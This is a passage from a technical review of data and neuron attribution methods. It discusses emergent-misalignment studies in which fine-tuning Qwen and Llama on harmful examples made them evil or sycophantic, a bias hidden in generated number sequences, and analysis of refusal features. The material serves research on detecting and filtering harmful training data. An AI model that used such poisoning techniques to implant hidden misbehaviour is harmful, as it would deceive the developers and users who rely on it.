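2. **Drop the connection between the inputs.** By the chain rule, the dot product equals −*v*ᵀ*Mg*, where *g* is the gradient of the training example's loss with respect to the activations at the chosen layer. The matrix *M* describes how a weight change that alters the activations on the training example carries over to the test input. Replacing *M* with the identity leaves −*v* · *g*.
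3. **Replace the gradient with a difference in activations.** The model reads the training prompt twice, once with the answer from the training data and once with the answer it would give itself. The score is *v* · (*a*training answer − *a*own answer). This is Projection Difference, which earlier work on "persona vectors" introduced.
4. **Drop the model's own answer.** This leaves *v* · *a*training answer, called Vector Filter, which measures how strongly the concept is present when the model reads the training example.

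Influence and activation can differ at every step. The effect of the first step depends on how much the curvature varies between directions. The second step changes what is measured more, because it removes the test input from the formula and so makes the ranking the same for every prediction. For a single linear layer that multiplies its input *h* by a weight matrix, *M* is exactly the identity multiplied by *h*test · *h*train, so the second step removes the factor that measures the similarity between the two inputs.

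The third step replaces the gradient with the difference in activations between the two answers, which is plausible but not derived. Training on an answer should move the activations towards those the answer produces, but the gradient depends on which changes would lower the loss, while the difference also includes anything else that distinguishes the two answers. The fourth step removes the information about what the model already does, so an example can score highly even when the model would have given nearly the same answer and has little to learn from it.

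Three constructed examples show how much the order can change. Suppose the concept is joking, the layer is linear, and −*v* · *g* equals the difference in activations.

| Training example | Concept in training answer | Concept in own answer | Hidden similarity | Score after step 1 | After step 3 | After step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.150 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
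| 3 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Each score ranks a different example first. Example 2 has the most influence on this test input, example 3 would teach the model the most about joking, and example 1 contains the most joking.

*Concept Influence* describes Projection Difference and Vector Filter as first-order approximations of influence on a concept. The derivation doesn't fully support this description, because it neither shows that *M* is close to the identity nor bounds the error from assuming so. It is more useful as a list of what the simple scores leave out.

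NA-Instances resembles the last step. Both methods measure how the finished model processes a training example, without accounting for what the model would learn from it. This comparison is an inference from the formulas, since neither Yu and colleagues nor *Concept Influence* makes it. The match isn't exact, because NA-Instances still depends on the test input and uses attribution scores instead of plain activations.

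### Filtering the data and retraining

The main experiments in *Concept Influence* concern emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in general. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets: opinions, medical advice, code and answers to school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Half the examples in each dataset were normal and half were harmful or wrong. A language model then judged how evil or sycophantic the fine-tuned models' answers were.

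The researchers ranked the training examples with influence functions, Concept Influence, Projection Difference and Vector Filter. For the two gradient-based methods, the test inputs were the fine-tuned model's worst answers. They then removed either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked examples and retrained the model.

Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially reduced the bad behaviour in every setting. For evil answers from Qwen, Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets, and the simpler scores often did about as well as influence functions. The ranking of methods varied by setting. Projection Difference was best at reducing Qwen's sycophancy after training on opinions or medical advice, and Vector Filter did well in several of the Llama experiments. In Llama, influence functions did worse than the methods that used a concept direction, for both evil and sycophancy.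 Fine-tuning on insecure code didn't make Llama misaligned, so that dataset provides little evidence about how well the methods work on Llama.

A small part of the data could cause most of the model's bad behavior. Training Qwen on all the code examples gave an evil score of about 1 out of 100, while training it on only the highest-ranked tenth or fifth gave a score about ten times higher. Normal examples can dilute the effect of harmful ones, so the number of harmful examples doesn't determine how badly the model behaves.

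Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematics dataset, and Projection Difference was less reliable there than the gradient-based methods. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the wrong answer doubles 48 instead of halving it. Nothing about this answer looks evil, so it probably has little activation along an "evil" direction. But if training on such answers pushes the model towards evil behaviour, that effect can still be detected from the gradient. This fits the fourth step of the derivation, after which the score depends on what an example contains rather than on how training on it would change the model.

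Vector Filter did best in a more realistic test, where the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on conversations written by volunteers. Training on all the conversations raised the model's evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 and its instruction-following score from 38 to 67. Training on only the 5 percent that Vector Filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. About 2 to 3 percent of the volunteers' conversations are toxic, and toxicity is usually visible in the text, so an activation score may be enough to find it.

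The simpler scores also take far less time. Scoring 1,000 training examples took 57 seconds with Vector Filter, 142 with Projection Difference, 1,170 with Concept Influence and 1,161 with influence functions. The last two times exclude approximating the inverse Hessian. Nearly all the difference in running time came from the estimator, since changing the target from a loss to a concept added almost nothing.

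### Separating the target from the estimator

The four methods differ in two ways, which makes it possible to examine the effect of each.

| Estimator | Target: loss on the model's answers | Target: concept direction |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients and curvature | Influence functions | Concept Influence |
| Activations | Not tested | Projection Difference, Vector Filter |

Influence functions and Concept Influence use the same estimator and test inputs and differ only in their target. Changing the target was enough to produce quite different rankings. The correlation between the two methods' scores was only between 0.37 and 0.45 on three of the four datasets, and the fourth, medical advice, did not show even this moderate agreement.

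The correlations with the activation scores support this. In almost every case, Concept Influence correlated more strongly with Projection Difference and Vector Filter than influence functions did. Concept Influence and influence functions both use gradients and the activation scores don't, so the stronger agreement most likely comes from the concept direction that Concept Influence shares with the activation scores. *Concept Influence* also concludes that attributing behaviour to the same vector leads methods to select similar examples.

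Concept Influence and influence functions differ in the weights they use as well as in their target. In Qwen, the concept direction was in layer 20. Weights in later layers can't affect an activation in layer 20, so Concept Influence leaves them out, while influence functions include them. Some of the disagreement could therefore come from the difference in weights. Limiting influence functions to the same layers would show how much.

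The empty cell in the table could be filled by ranking training examples by how similar their hidden states are to those of the test answers. Without such a method, the experiments show that the target matters but can't show how much disagreement the choice of estimator would cause if the target were a loss.

In one test, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge by recommending violence, and also mentioned identity checks and free-speech laws. The researchers grouped the training data by sparse autoencoder features and measured each group's influence on this answer. Influence functions ranked groups about legal terms, tax relief and cooking highly. Concept Influence with the "evil" direction picked out groups about crime, conspiracy theories and historical oppression. The results differed because influence functions targeted the whole answer, including the words about law, while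 Concept Influence targeted how evil it was. Ranking the legal groups highly isn't necessarily a mistake, because training on legal text may well have made the legal words more likely.

In Yu and colleagues' comparison, influence functions and NA-Instances differ in both target and estimator, so the small overlap between the two sets of examples could come from either difference or both. The results on concept directions suggest that the difference in target is partly responsible.

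A third ranking could test this. For the golden-tickets claim, one could take its most important neurons, use their combined contribution to "refuted" as the target, and rank the training claims by their influence on that target. If this ranking resembled the one from NA-Instances, most of the original disagreement would come from the choice of target. If it resembled the one from ordinary influence functions, most would come from the choice of estimator.

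So far the evidence concerns concept directions, which combine many units, rather than single neurons. The gradient-based scores in these experiments also covered only attention weights, because they needed less memory than MLP weights and gave similar results. The scores therefore don't measure how training changed the MLP neurons that neuron attribution usually ranks.

### Influence on a rule for refusing requests

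A target can also be a relationship between internal features and behaviour. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, studied when Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refuses a request. They chose 75 sparse autoencoder features whose activation differs between harmful and harmless prompts and fitted a linear model that predicts the log-probability of a response beginning "I can't". With the features' activations in a matrix *X* and the log-probabilities in a vector *Y*, the weights of the linear model are

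*W* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + λ*I*)⁻¹ *X*ᵀ*Y*

where λ keeps the weights from becoming too large. The weight of a feature is supposed to show how strongly it is associated with refusing.

Habibi and colleagues then used 200 fine-tuning examples, half refusals of harmful requests and half answers to harmless ones. They took a single training step on each example and measured the change in the features (Δ*X*) and in the log-probability of refusing (Δ*Y*). From these they calculated how *W* would change. A single step doesn't use the curvature, so this method is closer to gradient similarity than to an influence function.

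Measuring the two changes separately shows how an example acts on the model. One feature responds to requests to characterise religious and ethnic groups. Refusals and harmless answers changed its activation by similar amounts, but the refusals raised the probability of refusal more, so they had more effect on the feature's weight. A ranking based only on activations would not have shown this difference.

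Many training examples also affected features unrelated to their subject. Training the model to refuse a story about murdering a warthog strengthened the association between refusal and violent scenes, as expected. It also strengthened refusal's association with requests about religious and ethnic groups and weakened its association with questions about copyright permission.

These results explain the linear model, which only roughly approximates the language model. The linear model correctly predicted whether the language model would refuse for 64 to 70 percent of new prompts. On the set with both harmful and harmless prompts, its accuracy was 69.6 percent, while always predicting the more common outcome would have scored 68.0 percent.

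The signs of the linear model's weights are also hard to interpret. Habibi and colleagues found that most of the largest weights were negative, even for features that respond to harmful content, and attribute this partly to the language model's failure to refuse some kinds of harmful request. One result partly supports this: the language model refused only 32.0 percent of the prompts that most strongly activated the feature for religious and ethnic groups, compared with 42.9 percent overall. But the linear model has no constant term, the feature activations can't be negative, and the cut-off for predicting a refusal is around −28. Many weights would have to be negative to produce scores that low, whatever the features mean.

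Habibi and colleagues also removed examples that seemed to affect the wrong features and fine-tuned the model again. They measured accuracy using the probability of "I can't" on 5,000 prompts and a language model's judgement of the answers to 200 prompts.

| Model | Accuracy from probabilities | Accuracy from judged answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.812 | 0.850 |
| All 200 examples | 0.843 | 0.795 |
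| Examples removed automatically | 0.842 | 0.800 |
| Examples removed after human review | 0.867 | 0.840 |

Automatic removal made almost no difference. On the judged answers, it beat using all the examples by one prompt out of 200. Human review gave an improvement of nine prompts, but the model was still slightly less accurate than before fine-tuning. Habibi and colleagues ran each version only once and didn't compare it with removing the same number of examples at random. People may also have recognised the bad examples without the attribution scores.

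Their check on the stability of the scores shows more about how the target affects them. They fitted the linear model to different sets of prompts and recalculated the influence of the same 200 examples each time. The rank correlation of the scores was 0.86 between two large sets of harmful prompts. It fell to between 0.63 and 0.72 when one set contained only harmful prompts and the other also contained harmless ones, although the language model, training examples and method of calculation were the same.

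## What disagreement does and does not show

There are at least four possible reasons why Yu and colleagues got different explanations from instance attribution and neuron attribution, and researchers could check for each of them.

| Why the explanations differ | What would support this |
|---|---|
| They measure the effects of different interventions | Both lists pass their own tests by intervention, and the gap remains when everything else is the same |
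| They explain different outputs or cover different parts of the model | The gap shrinks when both use the same output and the same layers |
| One or both lists are poor estimates | A list fails its test by intervention, or changes a lot when someone repeats the calculation |
| The conversion between examples and neurons created the gap | The gap changes with the conversion's settings, or is just as large for random examples |

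Yu and colleagues' results are compatible with all four explanations, and more than one can be true at once. The difference between leaving out a training claim and silencing a neuron would be enough to explain the disagreement only if both lists were accurate, and the evidence for that is incomplete. Silencing the neurons chosen by neuron attribution changed many AVeriTeC verdicts in OPT and BLOOM, but almost none in Pythia. Yu and colleagues didn't remove the influential examples and retrain the models, so their experiments can't show whether those examples mattered.

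The two methods also covered different parts of the model, the classification layer and the MLP neurons, and may have explained different outputs. Yu and colleagues' formula for influence functions appears to use the loss on the label the model predicts. Their formula for neuron scores doesn't specify which label's probability it explains, but Dai and colleagues, who developed the method, used the probability of the correct answer. If Yu and colleagues did the same, the two methods explained different outputs for the 28 to 30 percent of AVeriTeC claims that the models got wrong. For example, if a model called a true claim false, instance attribution would explain the "refuted" verdict, while neuron attribution would explain the probability of "supported".

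Finally, the conversions alone could have produced a gap, because IA-Neurons keeps only one neuron per example and NA-Instances ignores the model's errors. The study shows that the lists differ, but not which of these reasons is responsible.

### When both explanations are right

Two accurate explanations can look contradictory when a prediction has many interchangeable causes of one kind and few of the other. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 if the fact appears at least once in its training data, and 0.1 otherwise. The fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland appears 100 times, while the name of a small town's first librarian appears once. Suppose also that the answer about Dublin depends on four neurons and the answer about the librarian on 400, and that the effects of silencing neurons add up.

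| | Dublin | Librarian |
|---|---|---|
| Documents that state the fact | 100 | 1 |
| Drop in probability without one of them | 0 | 0.8 |
| Drop without all of them | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Neurons the answer depends on | 4 | 400 |
| Drop when one of them is silent | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Drop when all of them are silent | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The total effect is 0.8 in every case. The scores for single documents and single neurons are all correct, and they differ only because the effect is concentrated in a few items or spread over many. This is why the librarian answer seems to depend heavily on the training data when we look at single documents, but hardly seems to have a location in the model when we look at single neurons. The reverse is true of the Dublin answer, which seems not to depend on the training data at all but to have a clear location in the model.

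The number of documents depends on what people wrote, while the number of neurons depends on how training arranged the weights. Neither determines the other, so a low score in one family of methods doesn't contradict a high score in the other. The example doesn't imply that common facts generally use fewer neurons.

Zhang and colleagues point out that leaving out one example at a time misses interactions between examples. One remedy is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages an item's contribution over every order in which the items could be added. For Dublin, whichever document is added first raises the probability by 0.8, and the other 99 add nothing. Each document comes first in one hundredth of the orders, so each scores 0.008 instead of 0. The librarian's document still scores 0.8.

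Shapley values can be calculated for both training examples and neurons, so researchers could use the same rule to divide credit among either. The scores for Dublin's documents would then add up to 0.8, and so would the scores for its neurons. However, calculating exact values for *n* training examples requires retraining on up to 2ⁿ subsets, so in practice researchers have to approximate them.

According to Zhang and colleagues, TracIn also avoids a limitation of leave-one-out scores and influence functions, which give identical scores to duplicate examples. It can give a higher score to the copy the model trains on first. In the Dublin example, the model's error on the correct answer is 0.9 when it trains on the first document and 0.1 when it trains on any later one. The gradients of the training document and the test question both contain this error, so the first document would score about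 81 times as high as a later one, all else being equal. But the usual version of TracIn scores every example at the same saved checkpoints, so exact copies still receive identical scores.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, uses induction heads to argue that timing matters for neurons too. Silencing an induction head in a finished model can show that the model depends on it now, but not that the head's formation gave the model its ability to learn from context. To test that, Olsson and colleagues changed the design of their models so that the mechanism could form within a single layer. One-layer models then developed this ability, which they normally never do. Even accurate neuron attribution on the finished model couldn't have established this.

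### Disagreement among feature attributions

Feature attribution methods all score the same parts of the input, so researchers can compare them directly, but the methods often disagree. Krishna and colleagues called this "the disagreement problem". They compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026). In the same study, 84 percent of practitioners said they had encountered conflicting explanations, according to *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026).

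Sarpong and Commey trace many of these disagreements to five choices, which users rarely see:

- what it means for a feature to be absent
- which baseline to compare the input with
- which path to follow from the baseline to the input
- which altered inputs count as similar to the original
- which quantity to pass back through the layers

Two methods can explain the same prediction differently only because they define a word's absence differently. Suppose "April" and "Fool's" always appear together in the evidence, and the model uses only "Fool's" to reach its verdict. One method replaces "April" with another word and leaves the rest of the text alone. The verdict stays the same, so "Fool's" gets all the credit. A second method calculates the expected output when only one of the words is known. Each word guarantees the presence of the other, so knowing either gives the same information, and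 Shapley values split the credit equally. The second method therefore credits "April" for the information it gives about the model's output, whereas the first measures only what the model uses.

Sarpong and Commey therefore consider it "usually ill-posed" to ask which of two methods is correct. They think the choice depends on which mathematical properties one wants an explanation to have. They cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no feature attribution method can have all of a small set of reasonable properties.

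But some methods do fail. Elangovan and Ting cite evidence that guided backpropagation, a method for highlighting the important parts of an image, mostly detects edges and gives similar results whatever the model has learned. Its disagreement with other methods therefore isn't a legitimate difference in perspective.

If two methods estimate the same quantity and get different results, at least one of them is wrong. That doesn't follow if they estimate different quantities, so for detecting errors, it is sensible to treat disagreement as informative only when both methods measure the same quantity.

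Measurements of different quantities can still be informative together, because they can test the same account of a prediction. If fine-tuning taught the model to recognise jokes and treat them as false, then retraining without the satirical claims should change the golden-tickets verdict, and so should silencing the neurons that respond to jokes. If only the silencing changes it, the account probably needs revising. Together, the two results suggest that the model may have learned to recognise jokes during its original training, on text that instance attribution didn't include.

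Elangovan and Ting argue that researchers should either name the method behind a claim or show that the claim holds under several methods, but not that methods must agree. In their experiment, three neural networks classified chest X-rays, and two methods highlighted the regions behind each diagnosis. They measured how much the highlighted regions overlapped before and after fine-tuning, using 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both times.

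| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 has the most stable explanations under LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 has the most stable under Grad-CAM++. A claim that one of these networks is more stable than the other therefore makes sense only for a named method. The experiment used images, but the same rule is useful for training examples. For instance, the same 30 MNLI pairs filled all of BLOOM's lists, but this is a result about influence functions in the classification layer and doesn't mean that BLOOM learned the task from 30 examples.

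### Whether to combine the two

Yu and colleagues infer from the different explanations that combining the two kinds of attribution could give a fuller picture of what a model has learned. The lists must differ for a combination to add anything, but a difference isn't enough. A list of random training examples would also differ from both, and adding it would make the explanation worse. The case for combining the lists therefore depends on evidence that each is accurate.

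Zhang and colleagues' view that the two families differ mainly in perspective is a good reason to borrow methods, such as Shapley values, but not to expect matching results. They cite earlier work showing that eight feature attribution methods all approximate the model near one input with a simpler model. The methods differ only in their definition of "near" and their measure of approximation error, but these differences alone can make their explanations disagree.

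Barez and colleagues hold that a mechanistic analysis has to examine a model's internals and make causal claims based on interventions. They say instance attribution doesn't meet these criteria, because it attributes a behaviour to the training data without examining the computation in between.

This is a little too strict about causation, because retraining without an example is an intervention, even though it isn't one on the model's internals. Neuron attribution doesn't automatically meet both criteria either, since integrated gradients only estimate the effect of a change, and testing that estimate requires silencing the neurons. Chen and colleagues arguably met both in their experiments on induction heads, because they changed the training data and measured the effect on a particular head.

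Barez and colleagues nevertheless include instance attribution in their survey, because researchers increasingly use the two approaches in sequence. They analyse the model's internals to form a hypothesis about where a behaviour came from, then test it with instance attribution or a search of the training data. The survey's example is *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), which introduced a way to translate a model's activations into ordinary language. In one of the paper's tests, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents that could read these translations did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed even without access to the training data.

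That last result is useful for checking a hypothesis, because training data that played no part in forming it can test it more independently. For the golden-tickets claim, a researcher might find that the important neurons respond to signs of joking, collect the satirical claims in AVeriTeC, and retrain the model without them. This seems more promising than merging two ranked lists, because the researcher would learn something about the hypothesis even if retraining had no effect, whereas a merged list would only contain both sets of results. However, Barez and colleagues describe a trend in research practice and don't cite a controlled comparison of the two strategies.

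### Which explanation suits which purpose

Instance attribution is the natural place to start when looking for dataset artifacts, because an artifact is a pattern in the training data and people can read the examples. Yu and colleagues suggest that finding artifacts may be the main use of both kinds of attribution, since the selected examples made poor training sets. Neuron attribution can help test whether the model uses the pattern, but the model may have learned the artifact even if the important MLP neurons don't seem to respond to it. For example, to notice that two sentences share many words, a model has to compare different positions in the text, which it does through attention, so a ranking of MLP neurons could miss this artifact completely. A more direct test would be to change the word overlap of a test pair while keeping its meaning.

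**Removing data.** Here too, instance attribution is the relevant family, because silencing a neuron doesn't show which documents to delete. Adding up the scores of single documents is a mistake, because each of the 100 documents about Dublin has a leave-one-out score of zero, but deleting all of them would lower the probability from 0.9 to 0.1. A low score also doesn't mean the model lacks the information in a document. If someone asks a company to delete a page with their address on it, a score of zero could mean that the model also learned the address from other pages and would still output it without that page.

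Deleting data can also affect what a model learns from the remaining data. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which deleting some personal information from the training data could make a model memorise more of the rest. Adding one person's information increased the memorisation of other people's by a factor of about 7.5. In another experiment, a model picked up a hidden bias from number sequences that a biased model had generated, so people can't always recognise harmful data by reading it. Barez and colleagues consider it an open question whether influence functions can reliably find the data responsible for an unwanted ability.

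**Editing or unlearning a fact.** Neuron attribution seems more relevant here, because an edit changes the weights and not the training data. But the unlearning experiments showed that knowing which neurons an answer depends on isn't enough to identify which weights to train. Attribution is more directly useful for choosing neurons to silence, although the effect of silencing them depends on how many neurons the answer uses. In the constructed example, silencing the ten highest-ranked neurons would remove all of the 0.8 for Dublin but only 0.02 for the librarian. The MLPs may therefore still hold a fact even if silencing the top neurons has little effect.

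Instance attribution can help researchers choose what else to test after an edit. Augenstein notes that edits can change more knowledge than intended and can also erase facts that are rare in the training data. If the documents that influenced one answer also influenced several others, it would be sensible to check those too. This is only a way to choose tests, and it could miss some changes because facts from unrelated documents may still share neurons.

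Neither instance attribution nor neuron attribution is enough to tell a user why the model gave its answer. A list of neurons means little to most people, and a list of training examples is easy to misread as a list of sources, even though influential passages often don't state the fact in the answer. Tools that search for exact matches have a similar limitation. For example, OLMoTrace finds parts of a model's answer that appear word for word in its training data. Barez and colleagues say that this works well for memorised facts but doesn't explain how a model combines information from several sources.

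Both families of methods also leave out the prompt, which may contain the real reason for a prediction. A useful explanation of the golden-tickets verdict might be that deleting the mention of April Fool's Day changes it, if someone has tested this. Most users couldn't check an explanation based on neurons or training examples because, as Augenstein points out, attribution takes a lot of computation and requires full access to the model's parameters.

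### Checks before reporting a disagreement

Each of these checks makes the next one easier to interpret, so the order matters.

1. **Use the same model.** Both methods should explain the same trained weights. If the instance attribution method combines several trained models, as datamodels and TRAK do, a difference could come from the particular training run.

2. **Explain the same target.** Choose one number, such as the log-probability of "refuted", and attribute it with both methods. For wrong predictions, decide whether to explain the label the model gave or the label it should have given. Changing the target alone can produce a different ranking of training examples, as the work on concept directions found.

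3. **Cover the same parameters.** If the neuron scores cover the MLPs, the influence scores should include the gradients of the MLP weights. If that takes too much memory, a smaller model or a few layers would be better than comparing the classification layer with everything below it.

4. **Compare the overlap with chance.** For training examples, the baseline is the overlap between random lists of the same length. For converted neurons, it is the overlap that the same conversion produces from random training examples, not the overlap with random neurons.

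5. **Repeat the calculations.** Two methods can't be expected to agree with each other much better than they agree with themselves. Suppose the scores from one method correlate at 0.5 when someone repeats the calculation, and those from the other at 0.6. If their errors are independent, the correlation between the methods should be at most about 0.55, the square root of 0.5 × 0.6, even if both measure the same thing. Repeating the calculation on one model measures this noise. Training the model again answers a separate question, which is whether the disagreement also occurs in other training runs.

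6. **Test both lists by intervention.** Retrain without the highest-ranked examples, silence the highest-ranked neurons, and compare the effects with those of random selections of the same size. Include groups as well as single items. If one list does no better than random, the finding to report is that the list failed. If both do better, the explanations can differ and still both be right, and only a specific account of the prediction can turn the difference into a conflict.
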